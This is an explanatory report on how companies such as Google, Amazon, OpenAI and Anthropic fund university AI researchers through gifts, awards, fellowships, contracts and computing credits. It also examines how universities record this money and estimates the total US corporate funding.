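# Corporate grants and awards to academic AI researchers: volume, concentration and conflicts of interest

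## How company money reaches university AI researchers

Technology companies fund some university research on artificial intelligence. They give cash prizes to professors and scholarships to doctoral students, and they pay for projects they want done under contract. They also donate computing time, endow professorships, help to found research centres and sponsor the conferences where the field's research is published. AI researchers have a particular reason to accept this support, since experiments with large models need computing power and data that few university laboratories own.

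Professors rarely receive this money directly. The company pays the university, and an office there classifies the payment. The classification determines who owns the results, whether the company may read a paper before publication, how much of the money the university keeps, and which ledger the university records it in.

### Gifts

Stanford University's policy *Gift vs. Sponsored Projects and Distinctions from Other Forms of Funding* (1979, last revised in 2022) distinguishes gifts from sponsored projects. In a sponsored project, the university and the payer sign an agreement with a statement of work. The agreement usually includes a line-item budget, a duty to return unspent money, and terms about who gets the data, inventions or reports. A donor "expects nothing significant of value in return" apart from recognition and the use of the money for the agreed purpose. Donors sometimes write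 "grant" when they mean a gift, so Stanford's staff decide which it is by looking at the proposal, the terms and the payer's intent.

An unrestricted gift is money that a company gives a university for a named researcher's work, with no contractual obligation to deliver results. *Contract Accord 11* (2019), published by the University-Industry Demonstration Partnership (UIDP), a membership body for universities and companies, lists terms that are incompatible with a gift. They include company review of draft papers, required progress reports, preferred access to results and the return of unspent money. The company may name the field, laboratory or researcher, but within those limits the professor chooses the research question and the university keeps the results.

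Many universities report gifts through their development (fundraising) offices, so a search of a university's research contracts can miss them, even though its accountants may later report the spending as research. Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969) allows the university to accept an anonymous gift if the donor specifies no line of inquiry, but normally bars research contracts that conceal the sponsor.

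### Faculty awards and student fellowships

Most AI professors who take company gifts probably receive them as faculty awards, which are prizes or small grants that a company gives after a call for proposals. The company shapes the topic before professors write their proposals. Google, for example, accepts proposals only in the research areas it lists. Google's *Application Companion* for the 2026 round names quantum computing as the focus, and Google's reviewers score each proposal partly on how well it fits the company's current interests. Google has sole discretion over who wins and how much each award is worth.

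After making an award, the company gives up most control over the research. Applicants to Google must describe how they will share their code and data, but if the award is a gift, that description is a statement of intentions and is not legally binding. The exceptions are mostly calls that require a particular product or method. Google usually does not pay those awards as gifts, and winners must release their software and models as open source unless they have a separate agreement. Amazon's awards are also unrestricted gifts, according to *Amazon Science*, a University at Albany notice to faculty. Amazon keeps no intellectual property and encourages winners to publish.

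Such money can be hard to trace in university records. The University of Washington's *Amazon Research Awards* (2026) tells professors to skip the form the university uses for research grants, because its Gift Services office handles these payments. It also asks departments to put the money in a gift fund the professor already has rather than open a new fund for each award. Google notes in its application terms that its awards may be paid from a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that pays out on the donor's recommendation, so the university's books may not name Google as the payer. Google's own list of winners, with names, universities and project titles, may be the better public record.

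Student fellowships work much the same way, except that the money covers a doctoral student's stipend, tuition and fees. The student proposes the research and the company judges the proposal. Google considers only students nominated by a university, and weighs how relevant their proposals are to its own research areas. Students apply directly to NVIDIA, which makes the graphics processors (GPUs) that much AI research runs on. A committee of engineers and senior technical staff selects them, partly for their work's potential influence on "the design, performance, or use of future GPUs".

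Neither NVIDIA's fellowship nor Google's entitles the company to the student's results. NVIDIA classes its award as an unrestricted gift, which under UIDP's criteria rules out a right to review drafts. Google places no intellectual property restrictions on its fellows unless they also work for it as interns, in which case its intern terms apply. Internship terms matter more at NVIDIA, where fellows must complete an internship before the award year starts. Stanford University classes fellowships for named students as "student aid" and handles them through its financial aid office, so it records them as neither research gifts nor contracts.

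### Sponsored research agreements

A sponsored research agreement is a contract under which a company pays a university for a defined project. Either the company or a professor can make the first approach, and the university's office for sponsored research keeps the record. At Stanford, such agreements with companies in all industries brought in $97 million in the 2025 fiscal year, over 20 percent more than the year before, according to *Targeted Changes Creating Big Impact*, a report by the university's technology licensing office.

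The inventor's employer generally owns the invention. Under the model terms in UIDP's *Contract Accord 6* (2019), the university owns what its staff invent, the company owns what its own staff invent, and they share joint inventions. In return for its money, the company may receive a licence to use the university's inventions, often non-exclusive and royalty-free, or an option, which gives it a fixed period to negotiate broader rights. Even after granting an exclusive licence, the university normally keeps the right to use the invention in its own research and teaching.

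Nearly all these contracts also contain a clause on publication. Under the usual terms, as described in UIDP's *Contract Accord 3* (2019), the company may read a manuscript, comment on it, have its own confidential information removed and delay publication long enough to file a patent. Arizona State University (ASU) allows up to 30 days for the sponsor's review. Stanford University allows up to 90, but refuses the clause if it has reason at the outset to expect the sponsor to try to suppress the paper or impose substantive changes. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, so a 90-day delay can make a paper miss a submission deadline. The usual clause does not let the company block publication, however. Some universities refuse to give sponsors any power of approval, and others grant it only in rare cases.

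UIDP gives papers co-written by professors and company employees as an example of when a company may want to approve the publication or edit the parts its employee wrote. A professor who takes a company's gift and writes alone may therefore be freer to publish than one who takes no money but co-writes a paper with the company's staff.

### Credits, chairs, centres and conferences

In-kind support is help other than cash, such as computing credits, access to models, data or staff time. Amazon combines cash with credits for AWS, its cloud computing business, and the credits can be the larger part. The University of Central Florida's *Call for proposals* (2025) mentions typical cash awards of $70,000 to $80,000 and credit limits of up to $250,000. Amazon chooses the topics and winners for both the cash and the credits, and it gains no ownership of the results. But the credits buy computing only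 from Amazon, and one of the award topics is work on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip.

Credits are also hard to count. According to UIDP, the company sets the value of a non-cash gift, and the university neither states a value in its receipt nor accepts the donor's. A total of the cash a university receives leaves out these gifts, and a total that includes them relies on the donor's valuation.

An endowed chair is a professorship funded by the income from an invested donation. UIDP lists chairs among the common uses of company gifts. The donor can specify the field, but the university normally appoints the professor, and under the rules for gifts the professor doesn't owe the company results or early access to papers. The development office would record the donation once, though the chair may last for decades.

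Research centres are harder to classify, because a company can support one through gifts, contracts or both, and the terms on topics, ownership and review depend on each agreement. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) describes large technology companies funding and starting centres that study the effects of those companies' own work on society. Affiliates programmes are a looser arrangement, in which member companies meet professors and students to discuss industry priorities and research directions. Stanford OTL counted 74 of these programmes across all fields in the 2025 fiscal year. The university now requires each member company to sign an agreement, partly to meet federal rules on disclosing funding.

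Conference sponsorship funds an event rather than a researcher, so ownership of results is not an issue. The Princeton Center for Information Technology Policy post *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* draws on the websites of 25 leading computer science conferences for 2019 to 2021. Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all among the ten sponsors that supported the most conferences. Top sponsors often gave more than $50,000 and received benefits such as exhibition space, private meeting rooms and access to databases of attendees who were open to recruitment. The conference's own website is usually the only public record of sponsorship. Some organisers publish no amounts, and others publish ranges. For example, a "Platinum" sponsor of one 2021 database conference might have paid anything from $16,000 to $31,999.

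The data don't support the word "controls" in that title. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich commented under the Princeton CITP post that it contained no evidence of control over the research agenda. He wrote that the conferences he had worked with covered their core costs from registration fees and spent company money on extras they could do without, such as student travel grants. That is one organiser's experience, but it is consistent with the benefits listed in the post. Sponsors were paying for contact with attendees, and none of the benefits gave them a say in which papers were accepted.

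### What the university keeps

Universities add a charge, called indirect costs or overhead, to most outside research money to pay for buildings, utilities, libraries and administration. The charge is set as a percentage of the project's direct costs, such as salaries and travel, not of the whole grant.

Suppose a company pays $100,000 under a contract with a 55 percent indirect cost rate. The university adds 55 percent to the amount spent on research, so the research receives $100,000 ÷ 1.55, or about $64,500, and the remaining $35,500 goes to the university. A gift free of indirect costs leaves the full $100,000 for research. To provide that much through the contract, the company would have to pay $155,000.

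The rate in the example is realistic. Stanford University's *Rates* (2021), a page the university keeps up to date, gives 55.3 percent for research on campus in fiscal 2023 and 54 percent in fiscal 2026. The calculation is a little simplified. Some direct costs are exempt from the charge, so a budget with many of them would leave more for research.

Universities usually take a share of gifts too. UC Berkeley's *Assessment and Distribution of the Campus Philanthropic Allocation and Research Administrative Fee* (2006, revised 2021) sets the charge at 10.5 percent of a research gift, which leaves $89,500 of the same $100,000. Stanford charges 8 percent on gift money as researchers spend it, which leaves about $92,600. Companies often object to these charges. Google stated in a 2024 funding call that its gifts were not intended for overhead, and NVIDIA allows no overhead on its fellowships. If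 a donor refuses the charge, Stanford University's *Infrastructure Charges* lets the department apply to pay it from another account. If the university's leadership rejects the application, the department must turn down the gift.

The terms of a company's funding also vary. When Google invited proposals for a 2026 programme on AI for science, Warner, who directs sponsored projects at the University of California, Irvine, told colleagues to budget for overhead at the full rate of 57 percent of direct costs, since the awards would come directly from a for-profit company. That rate leaves about $63,700 of each $100,000 for the research itself.

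This helps explain why a professor may value a small gift more than its size suggests. Professors also have more freedom in how they spend gifts, and UIDP warns companies that some may steer them towards gifts for this reason. It also warns companies not to use gifts to avoid overhead. Yet gifts are usually a small fraction of what a company gives a university, because most companies want something definite in return.

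### Why companies give and academics accept

Recruitment is the clearest motive, and it explains the compulsory internships and the databases of conference attendees. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of research on language technology, lists other motives from earlier work, including public trust and access to public research funds. Contracts give the company ideas it may use. Through credits and chip-specific awards, researchers learn to work with the company's products.

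Abdalla and Abdalla suspect that technology companies fund academic research for reasons similar to those of tobacco companies. They identify four aims in the tobacco companies' research funding: to look socially responsible, to sway universities' decisions, to influence what individual scientists study, and to find sympathetic academics whom the industry could use. They then look for parallels among technology companies. The tobacco companies' motives are known from documents that came out in litigation, but Abdalla and Abdalla concede that they cannot prove the same intent among technology companies.

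Academics seek company money mostly for practical reasons. Tax money is still the largest source of funding for university research in the United States, as Dietterich noted, but it can be slow. In a high-scoring sample answer in Google's guide for applicants, one applicant argues that federal funding moves too slowly for a study of young people and AI. Another applicant had no money for the graduate student who was to run their study.

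### Conflict of interest, and three ties that people confuse

These motives can create a conflict of interest, though none of them makes a piece of research wrong. Bosten and Kleinberg use the definition from Michael Davis and Andrew Stark's 2001 book on the professions. Under that definition, someone has a conflict of interest if they are in a relationship that requires them to exercise judgment on another's behalf and they have an interest that tends to interfere with that judgment. An interest is "any influence, loyalty, concern, emotion, or other feature of a situation" that tends to make the judgment "less reliable than it would normally be".

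Under this definition, a researcher can have a conflict of interest without acting on it. For example, a professor whose students are supported by NVIDIA fellowships has a conflict when she reviews a paper comparing NVIDIA's chips with a rival's, because the journal relies on her judgment and she has a reason to want NVIDIA's goodwill. The conflict exists before she reads the paper and remains even if her review is fair, so counting conflicts doesn't show how many papers are biased.

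A professor who takes a company's grant is tied to it by money. Another may work for the company part-time, or may write papers with its staff without being paid by it. Studies often measure one of these ties, and readers mistake it for another. Bosten and Kleinberg counted a paper as having a conflict if at least one author listed a company as an affiliation. That rule includes a paper that an unfunded professor wrote with a Google engineer, but misses one that a professor wrote alone with a gift from Google. The first paper is industry-affiliated. The second counts as industry-funded only if its acknowledgements name Google, because researchers who study funding rely on acknowledgements to identify it.

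## Company award programmes and what they pay

A grant can lead to closer ties with the company that gave it. Amazon, for example, assigns one of its researchers to every winner of its faculty awards, so the winner may end up working with the company's scientists. Faculty awards rarely exceed $100,000 in cash. The largest commitments go to whole universities or to groups of students, and much of their stated value can be computing credits.

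### How an Amazon award works

Amazon usually has several calls for proposals open at once. In spring 2026, the University of Washington notified its faculty of seven, including two on Trainium and others on robotics and security. Amazon's *AWS Agentic AI call for proposals* (2026) covered research on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The main topics were tools for building agents with little or no code, productivity software, groups of agents that work together, and agents for scientific discovery. Amazon also welcomed other topics, including safety. Professors could apply from 25 March to 13 May.

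Amazon recommends proposals of no more than four pages. Applicants for the agents award also had to list the open-source tools they planned to contribute to and the AWS machine learning tools they would use. The official criteria were scientific quality and potential impact on the research community, but Amazon added that it encourages research using machine learning tools, and gave its own as examples. Not every call in the programme includes this preference among its criteria. In Amazon's *Robotics call for proposals* (2026), the selection criteria are only quality and impact.

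Amazon explained in a 2024 FAQ that applicants may name an employee who knows their research and might act as its contact, but don't have to. An internal panel reviews the proposals, decides how much each winner gets, and finds a contact for any winner without one. Decisions take about three months, and Amazon doesn't give detailed reasons for rejections.

Even professors who win nothing have shown their plans to a company that may be working on the same problem. Amazon accepts no duty to keep proposals confidential and reserves the right to carry out similar ideas. Google warns applicants that their ideas may become public and that it may already be working on something similar. These terms don't give either company ownership of the research, but a cautious applicant would leave their best unpublished idea out of the proposal.

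Amazon capped the average award in its agents call at $70,000 in cash and $50,000 in AWS credits. According to the FAQ, the cash should generally support one or two graduate students, or a postdoctoral researcher, for a year, with some travel and equipment. It seems unlikely to cover two students in the United States, where Google's doctoral fellowship pays up to $85,000 a year for one student, according to UIUC's *2026 Google PhD Fellowship Program*.

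Amazon tells applicants to leave administrative overhead out of their budgets. The University of Washington tells its professors to include its standard charge on gifts within Amazon's cap, which leaves less money for research. The university also tells winners not to sign Amazon's gift letter, because only its fundraising office may sign it.

Amazon expects winners to report on their research through surveys or written updates. It also wants to hear about papers, talks, code releases and social media posts that mention the results. Under UIDP's criteria a gift can't require progress reports, but Amazon only expects them, and the call sets no penalty for not sending them. An award lasts a year and Amazon won't extend it, so a professor who wants more money from the company must apply again and has good reason to keep it informed.

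Winners may acknowledge Amazon's support in their papers "to the extent deemed reasonable". That leaves the decision to them, so some papers may not name Amazon. The company publishes a list of winners with their names, universities and project titles, but not the award amounts.

The number of awards is uncertain. Amazon announced 70 winners at 49 universities for its fall 2025 round, but *Amazon Research Awards recipients announced* (2026), the University of Washington's copy of the announcement, gives 68. The list has 71 names but 64 project titles, because Amazon lists the leaders of a joint project separately. In the previous round, Amazon named 63 winners, who shared 51 projects.

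Based on these lists, Amazon gave out roughly an estimated $4.5 million to $5.7 million in cash in the fall 2025 round, in addition to credits. This assumes the typical award of $70,000 to $80,000 reported by the University of Central Florida, and the total depends on whether the leaders of a joint project shared one award or received one each.

Part of the programme concerns Amazon's own products. Of the 63 winners listed for spring 2025, 20 won under the Build on Trainium call. One project was to develop automated tests for the software that prepares programs to run on Amazon's AI chips. Others used the chips for unrelated work, such as genome research.

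### Google's awards

Google's main faculty programme, the Google Academic Research Awards, shrank in its second year. In 2024, Google supported 95 projects led by 143 researchers, with up to $150,000 for each recipient. In 2025, it chose 56 projects led by 84 researchers, with a limit of $100,000. If the limit applied to each project, the most Google could have paid fell from $14.25 million to $5.6 million. If it applied to each researcher, the totals were higher but also fell by about 60 percent. Google may have paid less in either year.

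The topics changed too. Two of the three categories in 2025 covered privacy, safety and security, and one of those was specifically about using AI. For 2026, Research Connect's *Two Calls Launched Under the Google Academic Research Awards for 2026* describes one call on quantum algorithms and another on the security of quantum computers. An AI professor who doesn't work on quantum computing could have won an award in 2025 and have nothing to apply for in 2026.

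Google pairs each winner with a sponsor from its research staff, much as Amazon assigns a contact. Its application terms require the applicant's organisation to declare that it knows of no relationship that could create a conflict of interest in connection with the application, and that it hasn't agreed to do business with Google in return for the money. These declarations help to protect the selection process from favouritism, but they don't cover the conflict that the award itself may create if a professor goes on to study Google's products.

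In July 2025, Google also chose more than 50 assistant professors at 27 American universities for a separate award of $100,000 each in unrestricted funding (Vahdat, 2025, *A new award from Google for ML and systems pioneers in academia*). Google engineers and researchers selected them for work on the computing systems behind machine learning and cloud services. The awards cost Google at least $5 million, close to the most its main programme could have paid that year if that programme's funding limit applied to each project. Vahdat, a Google vice president, described the company's funding as only a small part of what academic research needs.

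Another Google programme promotes the company's AI chips, called TPUs. For 2026 it offered gifts of $25,000 to $100,000, plus free time on the chips, cloud credits and help from Google engineers, according to MIKE Lab's notice *Unlock Funding and Compute for Your ML Research!*. Professors could apply to do research with TPUs or to build them into university courses. Unlike most Google awards that require a particular product, these were unrestricted gifts, though Google expected winners to release their work as open source.

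Google's doctoral fellowship is unusual in excluding students who already have a comparable award from industry. Students with government or non-profit funding can still apply. The rule probably spreads industry fellowships among more students, but it doesn't stop a fellow's supervisor from taking money from several companies.

### Fellowships in bulk and grants to institutions

Amazon has put much more money into students than into its fall 2025 faculty awards. In 2025 it announced a two-year fellowship programme, which it valued at $68 million, for more than 100 doctoral students at nine American universities. The universities select the fellows, but Amazon asked them to favour work that could have a substantial effect on practical AI problems. Each fellow gets a senior Amazon scientist as a mentor.

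Amazon gives nine universities $1.1 million a year each in cash for fellows' tuition, stipends and fees. UCLA has 15 fellows, so it receives about $73,000 per student. All nine universities already had research collaborations with Amazon. They include Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, so the money went to places that were already strong in AI.

A university may have several Amazon programmes at once. UCLA's Samueli engineering school counted 42 doctoral students on Amazon fellowships in one academic quarter, worth nearly $1 million in total. They included the 15 AI fellows and 14 students whose fellowships support work on Trainium and come with an internship.

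At the UT Austin-Amazon Science Hub, a research centre at the University of Texas at Austin, control varies with the type of funding. The hub says its board of advisers chooses the student fellows, and it holds competitive open calls for research gifts. Amazon and the business unit that pays choose the sponsored projects, some without a competition.

Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, makes larger grants than the company's faculty programmes. Google's *We're announcing the 12 recipients of our AI for Science fund* reports that its first fund for scientific uses of AI was worth $20 million. In February 2026, Google (2026) opened a second competition with a budget of $30 million. When it named the 17 recipients in October, the total had grown to $36 million. Fifteen of them were universities, according to *State of AI Grants 2026* (2026) by Granted, a company that sells grant-finding software.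 An even split would give each recipient about $2.1 million, more than 20 times the usual limit on a Google faculty award.

These grants fund the use of AI in fields such as health and environmental science. Many of the researchers who benefit are biologists or climate scientists, so the $36 million doesn't measure Google's support for research on AI itself.

Georgia Tech received another $5 million from Google.org, spread over three years. When it announced the grant in October, it had $2.25 million for the first year (Georgia Tech, 2026). It plans to develop at least 15 AI tools for scientists, train more than 300 researchers and teachers, and connect scientists with Google's computing technology. It will also use the grant to fund 15 research projects and give technical help to about 30 more teams around the country. Some of Google's money may therefore reach researchers elsewhere as grants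 from Georgia Tech, and their universities might never record Google as the source.

OpenAI's largest commitment to universities in this period was NextGenAI, a consortium it launched in March 2025 with 15 founding academic partners, including Harvard, Oxford and MIT. OODA Loop's *OpenAI launches $50M grant program to help fund academic research* reports that the consortium's $50 million covers research grants, computing and access to OpenAI's models. Students, teachers and researchers can receive awards. The average is about $3.3 million per founding partner, but this is a poor guide to how much cash any of them got.

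OpenAI has since offered its products to individual academics. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers*, reported in July that its ChatGPT for Academic Researchers programme would start with 10,000 participants that summer. The programme reaches far more people than a faculty award does, though each participant receives access to a product.

Anthropic's *AI for Science program* gives researchers credits for its Claude models, mainly for work in biology and the life sciences. Researchers apply directly to the company, which considers applications once a month and grants up to $20,000 in credits for six months. Anthropic judges proposals partly on how much Claude would add to the project, and screens them for biological research that could enable harm.

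Anthropic gave $1 million in Claude credits to the University of Toronto's Data Sciences Institute, enough for 50 awards of the size it makes directly. The institute says in *DSI to lead initiative awarding $1M in Anthropic Claude AI credits* that its own scientific panel would choose the projects from a competition that ran from 20 July to 25 September 2026. Anthropic therefore doesn't decide who benefits, though the winners still have to use Claude.

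### The programmes side by side

The table covers programmes at four companies in 2025 and 2026. Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA, Apple and IBM have also funded academics, as have Chinese companies such as Tencent and Huawei, so the rows do not add up to an industry total or show which company gives most. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Programme | Year | Amount | Number | Form | Status in December 2026 |
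|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Academic Research Awards | 2025 | Up to $100,000 each | 56 projects, 84 researchers | Cash | Awarded |
| Google Academic Research Awards, quantum only (Research Connect) | 2026 | Generally up to $100,000 each | 2 calls | Cash | Applications closed 7 August |
| Google ML and Systems Junior Faculty Awards (Vahdat) | 2025 | $100,000 each | More than 50 | Cash | Awarded |
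| Google TPU awards | 2026 | $25,000 to $100,000 each, plus computing | – | Cash, chip time and credits | Applications closed 30 June |
| Google PhD Fellowship (UIUC) | 2026 | Up to $85,000 a year in the US | – | Cash | Applications closed |
| Google.org AI for Science (Granted) | 2026 | $36 million in total | 17 recipients | Cash and technical help | Awarded |
| Google.org grant to Georgia Tech | 2026 | $5 million over three years | 1 university | Cash | Running |
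| Amazon Research Awards, fall round | 2025 | Typically $70,000 to $80,000 in cash, plus credits | 71 names, 64 projects | Cash and credits | Awarded |
| Amazon award for research on AI agents | 2026 | Average of up to $70,000 in cash and $50,000 in credits | – | Cash and credits | Applications closed 13 May |
| Amazon AI PhD Fellowship | 2025–27 | $68 million in total | More than 100 students, 9 universities | Cash and credits | Running |
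| OpenAI NextGenAI (OODA Loop) | 2025 | $50 million in total | 15 founding partners | Cash, computing and model access | Launched March 2025 |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers (Campbell) | 2026 | Free access | 10,000 participants at the start | Product access | Started in summer |
| Anthropic AI for Science | 2026 | Up to $20,000 each for six months | Hundreds of projects so far | Credits | Monthly review |
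| Anthropic gift to Toronto's Data Sciences Institute | 2026 | $1 million in total | 1 institute | Credits | Applications closed 25 September |

### What credits are worth

Amazon's two-year, $68 million fellowship programme gives participating universities $10 million a year in cash and $24 million a year in Amazon Web Services (AWS) credits. About 70 percent of the announced value is therefore computing that Amazon supplies.

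The credits cost Amazon less than their $48 million face value, because cloud companies charge customers more than the service costs to provide, by a margin that varies. If each dollar of credit cost Amazon 50 cents, the whole programme would cost it $44 million, and at 20 cents it would cost $29.6 million. The 50-cent and 20-cent figures are only illustrations, and the universities would receive the same amount in either case.

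The cost of a credit to Amazon also depends on how busy its data centres are. If a student's experiment runs on chips that would otherwise sit idle, Amazon pays for little more than the electricity. If chips are scarce, the experiment may displace a paying customer, and the credit then costs Amazon close to its full price.

The value to the researcher may be different again. If a laboratory that had planned to spend $20,000 on AWS receives $50,000 in credits, it saves $20,000 that it can spend on something else. The other $30,000 buys computing that it hadn't thought worth paying for. That computing may be very useful, and it could matter more than cash to a laboratory with no other way to run large experiments. But credits can't pay a student's stipend, and they become worthless if they expire unused.

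Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* offers 10,000 scientists a year of Claude free or at a discount. A standard place, normally $20 a month, is free, and a premium place costs $15 a month instead of $100. At list prices, the discount would be worth $2.4 million if all 10,000 scientists took standard places and $10.2 million if they all took premium ones. These figures don't measure what Anthropic spends, which depends on how much the scientists use the models.

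After 12 months, the places renew at Anthropic's price for the plan at that time. By then a laboratory may have built its methods around Claude, and switching would take work. The discount helps scientists who couldn't otherwise afford the product, and it may also win Anthropic customers.

Credits are worth even less for some kinds of research because of restrictions on what they can buy. A researcher comparing Claude with its rivals can use Anthropic's credits only to run Claude. Anthropic's AI for Science programme covers the company's standard public models, but not unreleased models or fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose).

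Anthropic's AI for Science programme gives participants no exemption from the company's usage policy for research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The obvious way to study jailbreaks is to write and test them, but Anthropic takes action against any organisation whose prompts break the policy too often. The programme's credits are therefore poorly suited to safety researchers who want to test Claude's weaknesses, though they could support a biologist's work very well.

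## How much money there is in total

No one can say how much companies give to academic AI researchers in total. Amazon and Google don't publish how much each winner of their main faculty awards received, universities split their records between several offices, and computing credits have no agreed value.

The closest thing to an official count is the Higher Education Research and Development Survey, a yearly census of American universities that divides research spending by field and by type of funder. It doesn't identify individual companies or separate AI from the rest of computer science. Combined with the companies' own lists of awards, it gives a rough estimate of $15 million to $400 million a year in cash for the United States.

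### What the official survey shows

US universities spent $117.7 billion on research in the 2024 fiscal year, which for most of them ended in June 2024. Businesses paid for $6.36 billion of it, or 5.4 percent, compared with 5.5 percent in 2014. These figures come from a survey run by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and appear in *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026).

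That total is a poor guide to how much businesses spend on academic AI research. About half of the business money went to the health sciences, where it can include drug trials. Only 3 percent went to computer and information sciences, the category in which the survey places AI. The table shows who paid for research in that category, using figures from NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*.

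| Source of funds, fiscal 2024 | Computer and information sciences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | $2,597 million | 65.7% |
| Universities' own funds | $857 million | 21.7% |
| Business | $188 million | 4.8% |
| Nonprofit organisations | $110 million | 2.8% |
| All other sources | $108 million | 2.7% |
| State and local government | $96 million | 2.4% |
| Total | $3,956 million | 100% |

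Businesses pay for a smaller share of university research in computing than of university research as a whole, even though technology companies are rich. This is probably partly because the survey counts contracts as business money but records many gifts elsewhere, and technology companies make many of their awards as gifts.

NCSES released the fiscal 2025 survey in November 2026. In fiscal 2025, companies paid for $110 million of research at the University of Texas at Austin, according to UT News' *UT Holds No. 1 Ranking for Research Funded by National Science Foundation* (2026). That was 8 percent of the university's research spending and put it 14th in the country for industry funding. The $110 million covers all fields, so even there the amount for AI must be much smaller.

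Missing answers are a minor problem. NCSES (2025) received forms from 881 of 925 universities for fiscal 2024, and its estimates for missing data made up only 0.4 percent of total spending. The way universities have to classify the money is a bigger problem.

### Where the survey puts gifts, credits and fellowships

Under the instructions in NSF's *Higher Education Research and Development Survey* (2026), the form for fiscal 2025, some corporate funding for AI research falls outside the business category. The "all other sources" category includes gifts that donors designate for research, along with money from foreign governments and other universities. A Google award to a named professor would normally belong there. Money that a company gives through its own nonprofit foundation counts as nonprofit funding.

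The word "unrestricted" also means something different on the survey form than it does to the companies. On the form, an unrestricted gift is one that the donor has not set aside for research, and a university that spends such a gift on research reports it as its own money. An accountant who took Amazon's wording literally could mistakenly report an Amazon award this way. Outsiders couldn't easily spot the mistake, because NCSES keeps confidential how much of its own money each university spends on research.

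Gifts can also increase what universities appear to contribute. On the form, universities are supposed to calculate the overhead they could have charged on outside money but didn't, and report it as university funding. If a university with a 55 percent overhead rate spends a $100,000 gift on research and recovers no overhead, it can report another $55,000 as its own contribution, and may report nothing in the business column.

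Donated computing credits probably don't appear anywhere in the survey, because it covers spending from a university's operating funds, and a laboratory that uses donated credits spends nothing on that computing. If the same laboratory bought the computing from Amazon with a federal grant, the cost would count as federally funded research.

The survey counts a training grant only if it pays for work on an organised research project, so a company's doctoral fellowship may or may not count. Where the financial aid office handles fellowships, as at Stanford, the staff who complete the survey may never see them. The survey also excludes construction, so it doesn't count company money for a new laboratory building.

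Some AI research also falls outside the computing category. The form puts software engineering and computer engineering under electrical engineering, and robotics under mechanical engineering. It counts linguistics, which matters for research on language models, as a social science. Businesses paid for $186 million of research in electrical engineering and $188 million in mechanical engineering in fiscal 2024, almost exactly what they paid for in computing. When a project spans several fields, universities are supposed to divide its cost among them, but NCSES acknowledges that its fields don't always match how universities organise their departments.

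The survey's figure for business funding of computing research overstates AI funding for other reasons too. It covers all of computer science, including databases and networks, and counts money from banks and carmakers as well as technology companies. It also includes any overhead the companies paid. When one university passes part of a company's money to another, both can report it, so the national total counts some money twice.

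### Public money for computing research

Federal agencies funded nearly 14 times as much academic computing research as businesses did in fiscal 2024. The Department of Defense provided $1,151 million and NSF $910 million, according to NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form*. Some of the defence money probably went to large university-run laboratories, such as the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins, which spent $2.55 billion across all fields. Most AI professors can't readily apply for that money, so NSF's grants are a better comparison for them. Those grants were nearly five times the recorded business funding.

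These figures predate the recent disruption to federal research funding, as the AAU, an association of leading research universities, points out. The Trump administration has since cancelled many existing grants and made new ones more slowly. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reported on 21 September 2026, nine days before the end of the federal fiscal year, that NSF was more than $1 billion behind on its grants.

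That shortfall covers every field NSF supports. Computing accounted for about 12.7 percent of the university research that NSF funded in fiscal 2024. If computing bore the same share of a $1 billion shortfall, it would lose $127 million. Companies would have to increase their recorded spending on academic computing research by about two thirds to replace that money. The actual loss could be smaller if NSF caught up at the end of the year, or larger if computing was hit harder than other fields.

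The scarcity of new federal grants will take time to appear in the survey, because the survey counts money when universities spend it and research grants usually last several years. At UT Austin, federally funded research still grew from nearly $700 million to nearly $850 million in fiscal 2025. If new federal grants stay scarce, later surveys may show companies funding a larger share of computing research even if they give no more than before.

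### Estimating the total

Adding up the awards that companies have announced gives a minimum total. The table covers five Amazon and Google programmes from 2025 and counts only cash. The estimate for Amazon's faculty awards uses the lower end of the typical range and assumes one award per project.

| Programme | Calculation | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI PhD Fellowship, one year | 9 universities × $1.1 million | $9.9 million |
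| Google ML and Systems Junior Faculty Awards | 50 awards × $100,000 | $5.0 million |
| Amazon Research Awards, spring round | 51 projects × $70,000 | $3.6 million |
| Amazon Research Awards, fall round | 64 projects × $70,000 | $4.5 million |
| Google Academic Research Awards | 56 projects × $100,000 | $5.6 million |
| Total | | $28.6 million |

The first two rows are the most reliable because their amounts are fixed and all the money goes to American universities. Together they give a minimum of $14.9 million for the United States. The other three programmes also fund researchers abroad. Google's $100,000 is a maximum, so the last row may be too high. Some of the projects in the Amazon rounds may have little to do with AI.

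The minimum excludes contracts and awards from Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and many other companies. It also excludes OpenAI's $50 million university programme, because the company hasn't said how much of it is cash. Nor does it include credits. Amazon's fellowship programme alone provides $24 million of credits a year at face value, which would raise the minimum from about $15 million to $39 million.

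For a maximum, the obvious starting point is the $188 million that businesses paid for computing research. But most of the awards in the table are gifts, which the survey would normally record in other columns. The $15 million minimum may therefore not be part of the $188 million at all. A safer maximum adds the two columns where designated gifts and foundation grants belong:

$188 million + $110 million + $108 million = $406 million

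This estimate is almost certainly too high for computing. It counts all computer science as AI and every charity, foreign government and partner university in those two columns as a company. It could still miss some company money, including fellowships that universities didn't report as research and gifts they reported as their own funds.

The maximum depends most on the assumption that company-funded AI research fits inside the survey's computing category. Adding all business-funded research in electrical engineering, mechanical engineering, and mathematics and statistics would raise the maximum by $387 million, to $793 million. Much of that money must have paid for work unrelated to AI, such as research on engines or power systems, but the survey doesn't report that work separately.

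If half of the business-funded computing research concerned AI, it would be worth $94 million. Adding the $15 million in gifts gives about $110 million a year, which is near the middle of the range. This is only a rough indication of the likely scale, because the half is a guess not based on data and the two amounts come from different years. Universities could improve the estimate by using their own contracts to find out how much of the business money in computing pays for AI.

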